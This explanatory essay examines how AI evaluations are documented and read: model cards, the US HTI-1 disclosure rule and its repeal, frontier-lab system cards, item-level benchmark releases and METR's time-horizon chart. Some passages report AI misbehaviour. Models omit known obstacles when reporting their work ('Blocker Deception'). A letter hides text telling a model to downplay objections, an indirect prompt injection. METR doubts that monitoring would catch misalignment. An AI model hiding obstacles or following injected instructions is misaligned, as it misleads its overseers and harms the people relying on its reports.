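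*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers results that developers have scattered over cards, papers, blogs and rankings into one record per model. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and finds systematic gaps in reporting. Testing every model once on every benchmark would produce about 3.7 million results, so the collection contains fewer than 3 percent of those possible. Some of the missing results would be useless, such as a speech recognizer's score on a law exam, but a buyer who wants to compare two models on one task will often find that at least one of the scores is missing.

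The new records flag whether a score is reproducible and whether it is comparable with others, and readers can choose a view for researchers or one for everyone else. The designers interviewed ten stakeholders, while most people who write model cards interview none. A comprehension test is still needed to find out whether the general view works for people who aren't researchers.

### Analysts who are not engineers

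In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied analysts who use language models at work without formal training in machine learning. They first asked ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics to think aloud while reading three kinds of documentation for a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The experts read a standard model card, an automatically generated report of results by subgroup, and a mock-up of an interactive card that let readers type their own sentences, upload their own data and define the subgroups they cared about.

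The experts expected ordinary analysts to struggle with the standard card. One said it looked like "a summary of an academic paper", and another called it fantastic for an engineer but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. The experts thought the terms "precision", "recall" and "accuracy" would probably confuse people. Precision is the share of the program's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. In everyday speech, precision and accuracy mean nearly the same thing, so a reader can misunderstand the card without realizing that these are technical terms.

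They wanted more than definitions. One said, "Help me understand why this matters", and others wanted the card to suggest which subgroups to look at, because people without training may not know what questions to ask. The program in the example was also technically three models (a general language model, a compressed copy of it and a version adjusted for this task). It was unclear how much of the earlier models' documentation belonged on the card, and most outsiders would have been unable to work that out.

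The researchers then built a working interactive card and watched 20 analysts use it. They concluded that interactivity and careful design helped the analysts navigate it, and that plain language, visual cues and warnings made even the static parts easier to follow. They also argued for "productive skepticism", meaning a card should prompt people to probe a model before they trust it.

Letting readers try a model carries a risk that plain text does not, because a few correct answers can make the model look more reliable than it is. A program that is wrong 20 percent of the time will still get five sentences in a row right about a third of the time, and Vafa and colleagues' survey showed that people readily generalize from less evidence than that. Letting readers type in examples probably helps most when the results for subgroups appear alongside, so that readers can check a lucky run against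 them.

The researchers looked for common themes in interviews. This method can show which words and charts confuse people, much as the think-aloud readings of the radon leaflets did. The study does not show how many analysts understood a card correctly, or whether those with the interactive version would more often reject a model that was unsuitable for their data.

### A card required by law

In the United States, something very like a model card has reached a much wider audience than analysts alone. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programs. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*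 (2024), more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software.

The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added a condition that took effect a year later. Developers must disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that comes with the software, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a score for how likely a patient is to return to the hospital. These attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to see a plain-language description, on the screen or through a link.

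In a press release reprinted by Health IT Answers as *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the government said it wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether the algorithms behind their decisions were fair, valid, effective and safe. It therefore identified an audience and came close to identifying a decision, which is more than most model cards do.

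But even a complete card may not help a nurse decide what to do about an alert. Suppose the card reports that a tool catches 80 percent of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of other patients. On a ward where 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the tool flags 16 of them and 98 patients who don't have it, so about one alert in seven is right. In an intensive care unit where 200 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two alerts in three are right. The card would be equally accurate in both places, but it doesn't include the figure the nurse needs, which is how often an alert is right on that ward. Few people could work that out during a shift, but someone else in the hospital could calculate it once and post the answer.

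The rule required plain language but did not require evidence that readers understood it. No published study seems to have tested whether clinicians can interpret the source attributes, or whether reading them changes how they treat patients.

### The argument over removing it

The requirement will lapse on December 28, 2026, less than two years after it began. HHS proposed removing it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on December 29, 2025, and ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, the following October. ONC retreated from much of the rest of the proposal, cutting 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But the final rule still removes the model card requirement and, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the duty to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date.

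The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it made the proposal. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, the reasons given for the final decision were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues more broadly that fewer requirements will bring more competition and leave developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

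The EHR Association (2026), the software vendors' trade group, welcomed several of the changes while it was still evaluating the rule, but its statement does not mention the cards.

Most people who commented on the cards wanted to keep them. HealthLeaders reported that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the requirement "one of the most significant guardrails" at the federal level. Some commenters answered ONC's main argument by saying that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and oversee safety, so it hardly mattered how often a doctor opened the card at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic adds that a committee could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with what the tool did. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens the claim that another agency is already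 overseeing them.

ONC observed that clinicians rarely opened the cards, but they may have had no time, had trouble finding the link, or had a question the card didn't answer. A better card would fix the last two problems. The lack of evidence that the cards are useful means little, because nobody has run the test that could provide it. Researchers could have given two groups of clinicians the same alerts, one group with the card and one without, and compared their decisions. Others have run this kind of test with consumers and the drug facts box, a short table of a medicine's benefits and harms.

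The cards' defenders are probably right that purchasing committees read them, but neither Nonalgorithmic nor the commenters it cites give figures on how many committees used the cards or rejected a tool because of one. HTI-1, however, was meant for clinical users. If the cards' readers were purchasing committees, requiring developers to build displays for doctors was a waste, and ONC could have dropped the displays and kept the document. That would have addressed ONC's complaint about bedside use and most of its opponents' complaint about losing the evidence.

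From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small practice may have neither the bargaining power nor anyone who knows what to ask for.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff overrule a tool, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in six states, where AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and the total rose to 84 percent after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

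These figures may reflect a dreadful error rate, but a system built to approve the clear cases and pass every doubtful one to a person would produce the same figures while working as intended. To interpret them, an official would have to know what "not approved" meant and how long patients waited for the review. A line under intended use could have explained the term, but the waiting times could only come from records of the system in operation.

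### How the format does by the communication standard

The template does best on the second of the five questions from the radon work, which is about the facts that a decision depends on. It has places for the task, the error rates and the conditions of testing, and its ethical section covers who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Few documents about AI call for as much. In practice, perhaps one card in 25 on Hugging Face included results in 2022.

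The model card does less well at naming its audience and the decision it should inform. It tries to serve seven kinds of reader in two pages, which is too many. A developer comparing two smile detectors and a man misjudged by one of them have almost no questions in common. The order of the sections suits the developer, since the card begins with the version number and the type of model.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results by group, a demand shaped by detailed knowledge of how face recognition had failed and who had suffered. The proposal was not based on research into what readers believe, such as what policymakers think "90 percent accurate" means or whether they expect a low error rate in testing to hold in actual use. Someone who does expect that will misread even a flawless card. Crisan and colleagues did talk to readers, but more about the cards than about the beliefs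 people bring to them.

Model cards use engineers' vocabulary. The toxicity card reports its results as "pinned AUC", a measure of how well the program separates toxic comments from harmless ones that mention a given group, and most legislators would stop reading there. HTI-1 went further by requiring plain language. None of this work measured how well readers understood what they read.

A developer could fairly object that model cards shouldn't be judged by whether the public can understand them. The cards were made mainly for people who build things with models, and for them "false discovery rate" is quicker and clearer than any paraphrase. The expert who said the standard card was fantastic for an engineer meant it as praise. Rewriting every card for the public would take time that developers already decline to spend, and might produce a document too vague to be useful to anyone.

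That is a good defense of the jargon, but it doesn't excuse the empty sections, which are a problem for engineers first. It also doesn't fit well with the original proposal, which listed policymakers and affected people among the cards' readers, or with a federal rule that sent the cards to doctors and nurses. Those readers need a separate page written for the decision they face. Its numbers can come from the developer's card, if the card includes them.

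## The reports published with the newest AI models

Companies publish system cards with their largest models, covering capabilities, tests and safeguards, and new cards appear in quick succession. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 described Claude Fable 5.1, and another described Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on November 9. System cards are the most detailed public documents about these models, so an official who wants to know how reliable a model is might reasonably start with them.

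### How the reports use their pages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with an executive summary, whose first paragraph mentions gains in coding, computer use, mathematics and long professional tasks. The summary then covers whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, speed up AI research or attack computer systems, and how it responds to harmful requests. It includes the tests and the company's conclusions but does not identify its intended readers. Anthropic's cards are also very long. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the June 2026 card, lists it at 319 pages.

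OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a two-page, seven-point safety overview, which OpenAI also publishes as a separate page. The table of contents shows how much space each subject gets.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Safety overview | 4–6 |
| Harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model | 7–17 |
| Health | 17–19 |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 19 |
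| Alignment (whether the model acts as people intend) | 20–43 |
| Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | 43–70 |
| Dangerous capabilities | from 71 |

Health and factual errors, the topics closest to what most people use a chatbot for, together take up about three of the first 70 pages. Some tests in the alignment chapter are also relevant to ordinary work, such as a test of whether the model is honest with users when its search tool is broken. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moved its coverage of dangerous capabilities close to the front.

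Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a narrower purpose. It opens with an executive summary of about three pages, followed by chapters on safeguards, weapons (pages 21 to 32), cyberattacks (33 to 39), manipulation (40 to 54) and loss of human control (from 63). Google introduced its approach in a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

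OpenAI is careful about test conditions. It gives 95 percent confidence intervals for some results and explains that it ran many tests without the safeguards in the finished product. According to a change log, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the tests wrongly. In the same log, it warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

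The report also warns that error rates on its hardest prompts do not represent ordinary use, because those prompts were chosen after earlier models had handled them badly. This warning is honest and prevents a likely misreading, but it doesn't give readers the error rate for ordinary use.

The seven-point overview gives readers even less information. Five of the points compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, the new model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Without knowing how many flags the old model received, readers cannot tell whether such misbehavior is now rare or only less common. None of the seven points gives a success rate for an ordinary task.

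The companies say more about everyday work on their models' launch pages. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and drafting summaries. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Sol its "go-to model for everyday work" and includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". However, GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

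Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to make a web app's pages load faster. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 87 to more than 99 percent. With that range in mind, someone whose app resembles the one in Anthropic's test can use the figure, but it doesn't show how well the model would do an unrelated task, such as handling a stack of letters.

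### A council with 200 letters

In Britain, residents can write to their local council to object to a proposed building. A planning officer summarizes the objections for the councilors who decide whether to approve it. Suppose a council receives 200 letters about one application and wants to know whether an AI model can write the summary without anyone checking it against the letters.

Suppose reading the letters takes ten hours, worth £400, and would catch 90 percent of serious omissions. Suppose also that a serious omission costs £10,000 on average, counting both the resident whose objection nobody considered and the council, which may have to make the decision again. Under the rule for when to check an AI answer (*pdC* > *k*), reading the letters is worthwhile if the model leaves out something serious in more than 400 ÷ (0.9 × 10,000), or about 4.4 percent, of summaries, so the officer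 needs to find out whether the model's rate is above or below that.

The officer already knows from OpenAI's launch page that the company offers GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work. But nobody can convert the model's OSWorld 2.0 score for operating a computer into a rate of missed objections.

The officer might then turn to page 19 of the GPT-6 Astra card, where OpenAI tests for hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Users are more likely to flag wrong answers, so an error rate from those cases would probably overstate the rate for ordinary letters. A hallucination is something false that the model adds, but the officer is at least as worried about what the model might leave out.

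The card's chapter on robustness gives a more useful figure, for attacks called indirect prompt injection. An applicant could, for example, submit a letter with hidden text telling the model to describe all the objections as minor. In OpenAI's tests, the share of such attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. This figure would be useful to a council that accepts documents from strangers, but the seven-point overview says only that the model is "significantly more robust".

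*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the safety overview in the GPT-6.2 card, where OpenAI disclosed that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If 12 of the officer's 200 letters were scans that the model could not read, it might summarise the other 188 without mentioning the problem. An officer who knew this could ask for a numbered entry for every letter, but the card covers the subject under the heading "Blocker Deception", which few planning officers would think to look up.

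The officer can conclude from the summary of the Opus 5.5 card that the model would probably not refuse the job, since Anthropic found that it rarely refused harmless requests. The gains in "long-horizon professional work" are encouraging, but the opening paragraph gives no rates and compares the model only with other Claude models. A later section of the card may report a more relevant test, but the officer would have to know what Anthropic calls the test to find it.

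The most relevant description of a weakness comes from Anthropic's tests for biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which participants worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty and the relative importance of technical details".

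This is nearly the kind of statement the officer needs, because it separates a task the model does well from one it does badly. It suggests that the model could gather the objections but should not be trusted to rank them. It is unknown, however, whether a weakness in biology carries over to complaints about parking and drainage. The passage is in a chapter on weapons, where Anthropic had to describe what the model does badly to argue that it falls short of a danger threshold. Anthropic has no comparable reason to describe how the model fails at office work.

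Google's report would help the officer least. The headings for its first 90 pages are about safeguards and severe risks, and there is no reason to expect a test of summarizing letters in those pages.

The officer cannot tell from any of this whether the rate is above or below 4.4 percent. Even a published accuracy of 99 percent might not be enough to tell. If the letters raise 25 points and the model has an independent 99 percent chance of including each one, it will leave out at least one point in 22 percent of summaries. The officer would need to know whether the 99 percent referred to points or to whole summaries, and how serious the missing points were.

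The council would do better to run the model on past applications that officers have already summarized. About 70 summaries in a row without a serious omission would make an omission rate above 4.4 percent unlikely. Forty would not be enough, since a model that makes serious omissions in 7 percent of summaries would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing 40 without one. OpenAI's warning about the absence of observed failures also applies to the council's tests.

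### Writing for specialists

OpenAI introduces its seven points as "the most important things to know about the safety of this launch", but doesn't say who needs to know them or for what decision. That is a poor start by the communication standard. The reports are better on facts, particularly test conditions, but the facts mostly concern decisions about severe risks. OpenAI's warnings against treating its error rates as typical suggest that its staff thought about how readers might misinterpret them, though they could have learned more by asking readers.

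The clarity of the language varies even within a page. OpenAI clearly explains its "Critical" level for cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Six points later, it reports a "Pareto improvement", which here means that the model handles harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. No published study seems to have tested whether people outside the field understand system cards.

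A developer could object that these reports serve a different purpose, which is to provide evidence about a model's dangers. An AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon could harm even someone who has never used a chatbot. Companies decide whether to release a model partly by comparing it with danger thresholds that they set themselves, so regulators and outside researchers need to see the evidence. Planning officers don't have to read about viruses, because specialists can read the reports and tell everyone else what matters. People also use a general-purpose model for countless tasks, so no company could publish a success rate for each.

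A 90-page report on severe risks may be what a regulator needs, and shortening it for the public could remove the details that let readers question the company's conclusions. Specialists want more detail. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, which discusses an earlier model, called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

The argument is weakest where it assumes that specialists will pass the message on. Mowshowitz does so regularly, and the post on the Fable and Mythos 5.2 card has 37 headings. But its readers already follow the subject, and a typical verdict is "Number go up. Number not yet high enough to trigger new threshold." Mowshowitz also concentrates on what is new and tries to skip results that look as expected. That suits regular readers, but a council would want to know about a model's steady, unsurprising performance at office work. One example doesn't establish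 how common such intermediaries are, and nobody seems to have counted them, but few appear to write for people like planning officers.

Even a willing intermediary can explain only what a company has published. Results on a model's resistance to cyberattacks, for example, don't show how often it drops an objection from a letter. Companies could publish more results without testing every possible use. OpenAI already builds some of its safety tests from difficult examples in real conversations. It could also randomly sample conversations involving each of the 20 most common tasks, remove personal details, and publish how often the model did each task acceptably.

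### What outside experts can check

Even the specialists who test a model have limited information about it. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic included a summary of the work in the system card. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests (METR, 2026). It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify whether the company had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

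In October 2026, METR published a separate review of a risk report's claim by Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

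METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reader with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring too favorably. A specialist who passes on a developer's conclusion may therefore be unable to check it, so readers need to know what evidence the specialist was allowed to see.

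Results on ordinary tasks should be much easier to check. A developer may have good reasons to withhold details about weapons or its own security, but few of those reasons apply to a test of summarizing letters. If the developer published the letters, summaries and scores, any competent researcher could verify the result without a special agreement.

### Releasing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for routinely publishing this kind of detail. Developers and researchers would release the content of each test question, or item, along with the test conditions, the model's response and the score. They already produce these records whenever they run a benchmark, but usually discard them after calculating the average. To show that the idea is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses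 from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

Such records would let people calculate an error rate for their own kind of work. Suppose a developer reports that its model left out an important point in 4 percent of 1,000 summaries. That is just under the council's threshold of 4.4 percent, so the officer skips the check. But the item-level records show that the model failed on 12 of the 100 bundles of residents' letters, or 12 percent, and on 28 of the 900 business reports. Although 100 tests is a small sample, the true error rate on letters is very likely above 4.4 percent, so the officer should do the check.

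Outsiders could also find faulty questions. One standard method measures a question's difficulty, meaning how many models get it wrong, and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If the strongest models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found faulty items in τ-bench.

Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder, illustrate the limits of averages. In a comparison by the archive's creators, 72 models from after June 2024 tended to score higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 models from before November 2023 did on MMLU. The averages are consistent with three explanations: the newer models may have been more capable, MMLU-Pro may have become too easy, or its questions may have ended up in the models' training data.

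The risk that test questions will end up in training data is also the main objection to publishing them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that openness about procedures makes benchmarks more valid while openness about individual items makes them less so. In their model, an item's power to distinguish between the best systems is

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and *z* is how far developers or models have been exposed to the item, from 0 to 1. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty matches ability, because a question that every system passes or every system fails cannot separate them. Exposure of 0.5 halves the item's value. A benchmark's validity, *B*, is the weighted sum of these values, and the random part of the error in its scores has a variance proportional to 1/*B*². If half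 the validity is lost, that variance quadruples.

Replacing exposed questions gets more expensive as models improve, since only a few experts can write questions that are hard for the best models. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret, publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them, and putting an independent body in charge. Supporters of the item-level proposal reply that contamination is manageable and does less harm than decisions based on poorly validated scores.

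The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Esposito and Zhang mostly want to keep being able to rank the leading models, which takes very hard questions. The council needs an error rate on letters that many people could write and mark, so the letters would be fairly easy to replace. Leaks would still do damage, because a model trained on the test letters would seem more reliable than it was.

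A compromise would be to publish each item's document type, conditions and score, and withhold its text until the item is retired. Outsiders could then calculate the 12 percent, but would have to wait to look for faulty questions. Most councils would need someone to do the calculation for them, since a file with millions of responses is no easier for a planning officer to use than a 319-page report. An association of councils could do it once and send every member the error rate for residents' letters.

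## METR's chart of the length of task AI can complete

METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, summarizes thousands of test runs as one length of time per model. Its chart plots each major model's release date against the length of software task the model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The lengths rise exponentially, from seconds for 2019 models to hours for 2026 models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart also helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

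### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the number on the chart, the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

METR's method requires tasks of known length. Most are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function to a specification, and a program marks each result as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the set that METR used in early 2026. For 29 percent of them, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's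 estimate.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In the version that METR uses, a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and the chance is one half. Every doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount, so the curve depends on the logarithm of task length. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other success rate:

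*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

### Working out the rest of the curve

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, cites a 50 percent horizon of just over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These match METR's scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. A 137-minute task is 5.5 times as long as a 25-minute one and has four times the odds of failure (1:1 rather than 1:4), so *β* is about 0.81.

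| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours, and fail a fifth of those that take 25 minutes.

These percentages describe groups of tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Readers can't tell from the horizon which tasks are which.

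Many buyers want a system that hardly ever fails, so they may look for the task length at which the curve shows 99 percent success. For GPT-5, the formula gives 29 seconds. Epoch AI made a similar extrapolation for a model with a one-hour horizon and got less than a minute, but warned that there is too little data for such estimates.

The 99 percent horizon depends heavily on the 80 percent horizon. If the 80 percent horizon were 50 minutes instead of 25, the 99 percent horizon would be ten times as long, at nearly five minutes. An error of that size is possible, because METR found that other reasonable curves can double the 80 percent horizon of a recent model.

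Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, estimated on METR's website that measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole set contains. With 30 tasks, a model that succeeds 97 percent of the time would have a 40 percent chance of passing every one. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2 percent of them were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

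The ordinary curve is doubtful even for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. An office that split a 25-minute job into shorter ones might expect the table's 97 percent success rate on each, but get a rate much closer to 80 percent.

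### METR's latest estimates

Estimated horizons have since become much longer and much less certain. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart in February 2026, with an estimated 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally, because the task set has few long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses.

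METR also showed that a model's 50 percent horizon can fall when its performance improves. It recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as though the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so failing some five-minute tasks can make a model look better at day-long ones. In another check, METR left out the publicly available tasks. The horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine learning tasks at which the model excelled.

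In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The next round of METR's results came out on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

This round included much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An official would learn more about the models' judgment from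 those two descriptions than from a time horizon in hours.

### What people take the chart to mean

MIT Technology Review has called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". In January 2026, Kwa published a list of clarifications, several of which address mistakes an official could easily make.

The hours on METR's chart are how long tasks take a person, but the horizon is sometimes misread as how long an AI system can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), for example, describes METR's aim as measuring "how long AI systems could work on their own". Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a manager who checked on an agent with a two-hour horizon after two hours might find that it had gone wrong an hour and a half earlier.

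Another mistake is to apply the horizon outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Kwa reports that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. If that ratio held for GPT-5, its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 3.4 minutes. Models have become much better at using computers since then, so the gap may be smaller now. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict whether a model can do it. On a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, and whether a model could complete it.

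People also overestimate the chart's precision. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the same odd tasks affect them all, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last.

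Finally, a two-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand AI every task shorter than two hours. Kwa notes that some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more before it is worth automating, especially where errors are hard to spot. METR's tasks resemble work that a new hire or freelancer could do from written instructions, so an experienced employee who knows the project may need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

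Kwa doubted that clarifications like these would survive retelling, and two retellings support his doubt. A month later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported METR as finding that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling was in the length of task AI can complete at a fixed success rate. If GPT-5's horizon doubled and the curve kept its shape, failures on 25-minute tasks would fall from 20 percent to about 12, which is a real improvement but hardly twice as good. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* correctly describes the 50 percent success rate, but then, on the same page, summarizes the chart as the length of work that AI "can complete reliably".

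### A good measure of a trend

The case for METR's chart is strong because most benchmark scores mean nothing to an outsider and stop being useful once every model scores near 100 percent. Cotra calls METR's approach the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. A legislator who has never heard of a benchmark knows the difference between a ten-minute job and a day's work. The same scale covers models from GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person about a second, to Opus 4.6.

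The trend is also much more trustworthy than any single point on it. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. Plausible systematic errors moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If METR had timed slow workers and every task really took half as long as it thought, each horizon would be halved, but a model whose horizon was four times as long as another's would still have one four times as long.

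That protection fails if the errors grow with task length. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no recorded human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Equal multiples on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, which would make it impossible to say whether a new model was a big leap. This is a good reason to distrust headlines about the size of a leap. It matters less to a legislator who wants to know whether a law written around today's software agents will soon be out of date, because steady doubling over several years is useful evidence on that question.

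### A poor guide to reliability

The chart is much less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. In 2025 Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if AI could do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer was that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. The best systems at the time had a horizon of about an hour for software, but they succeeded on little more than 40 percent of a benchmark of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds. A similar chart for chess would have shown horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

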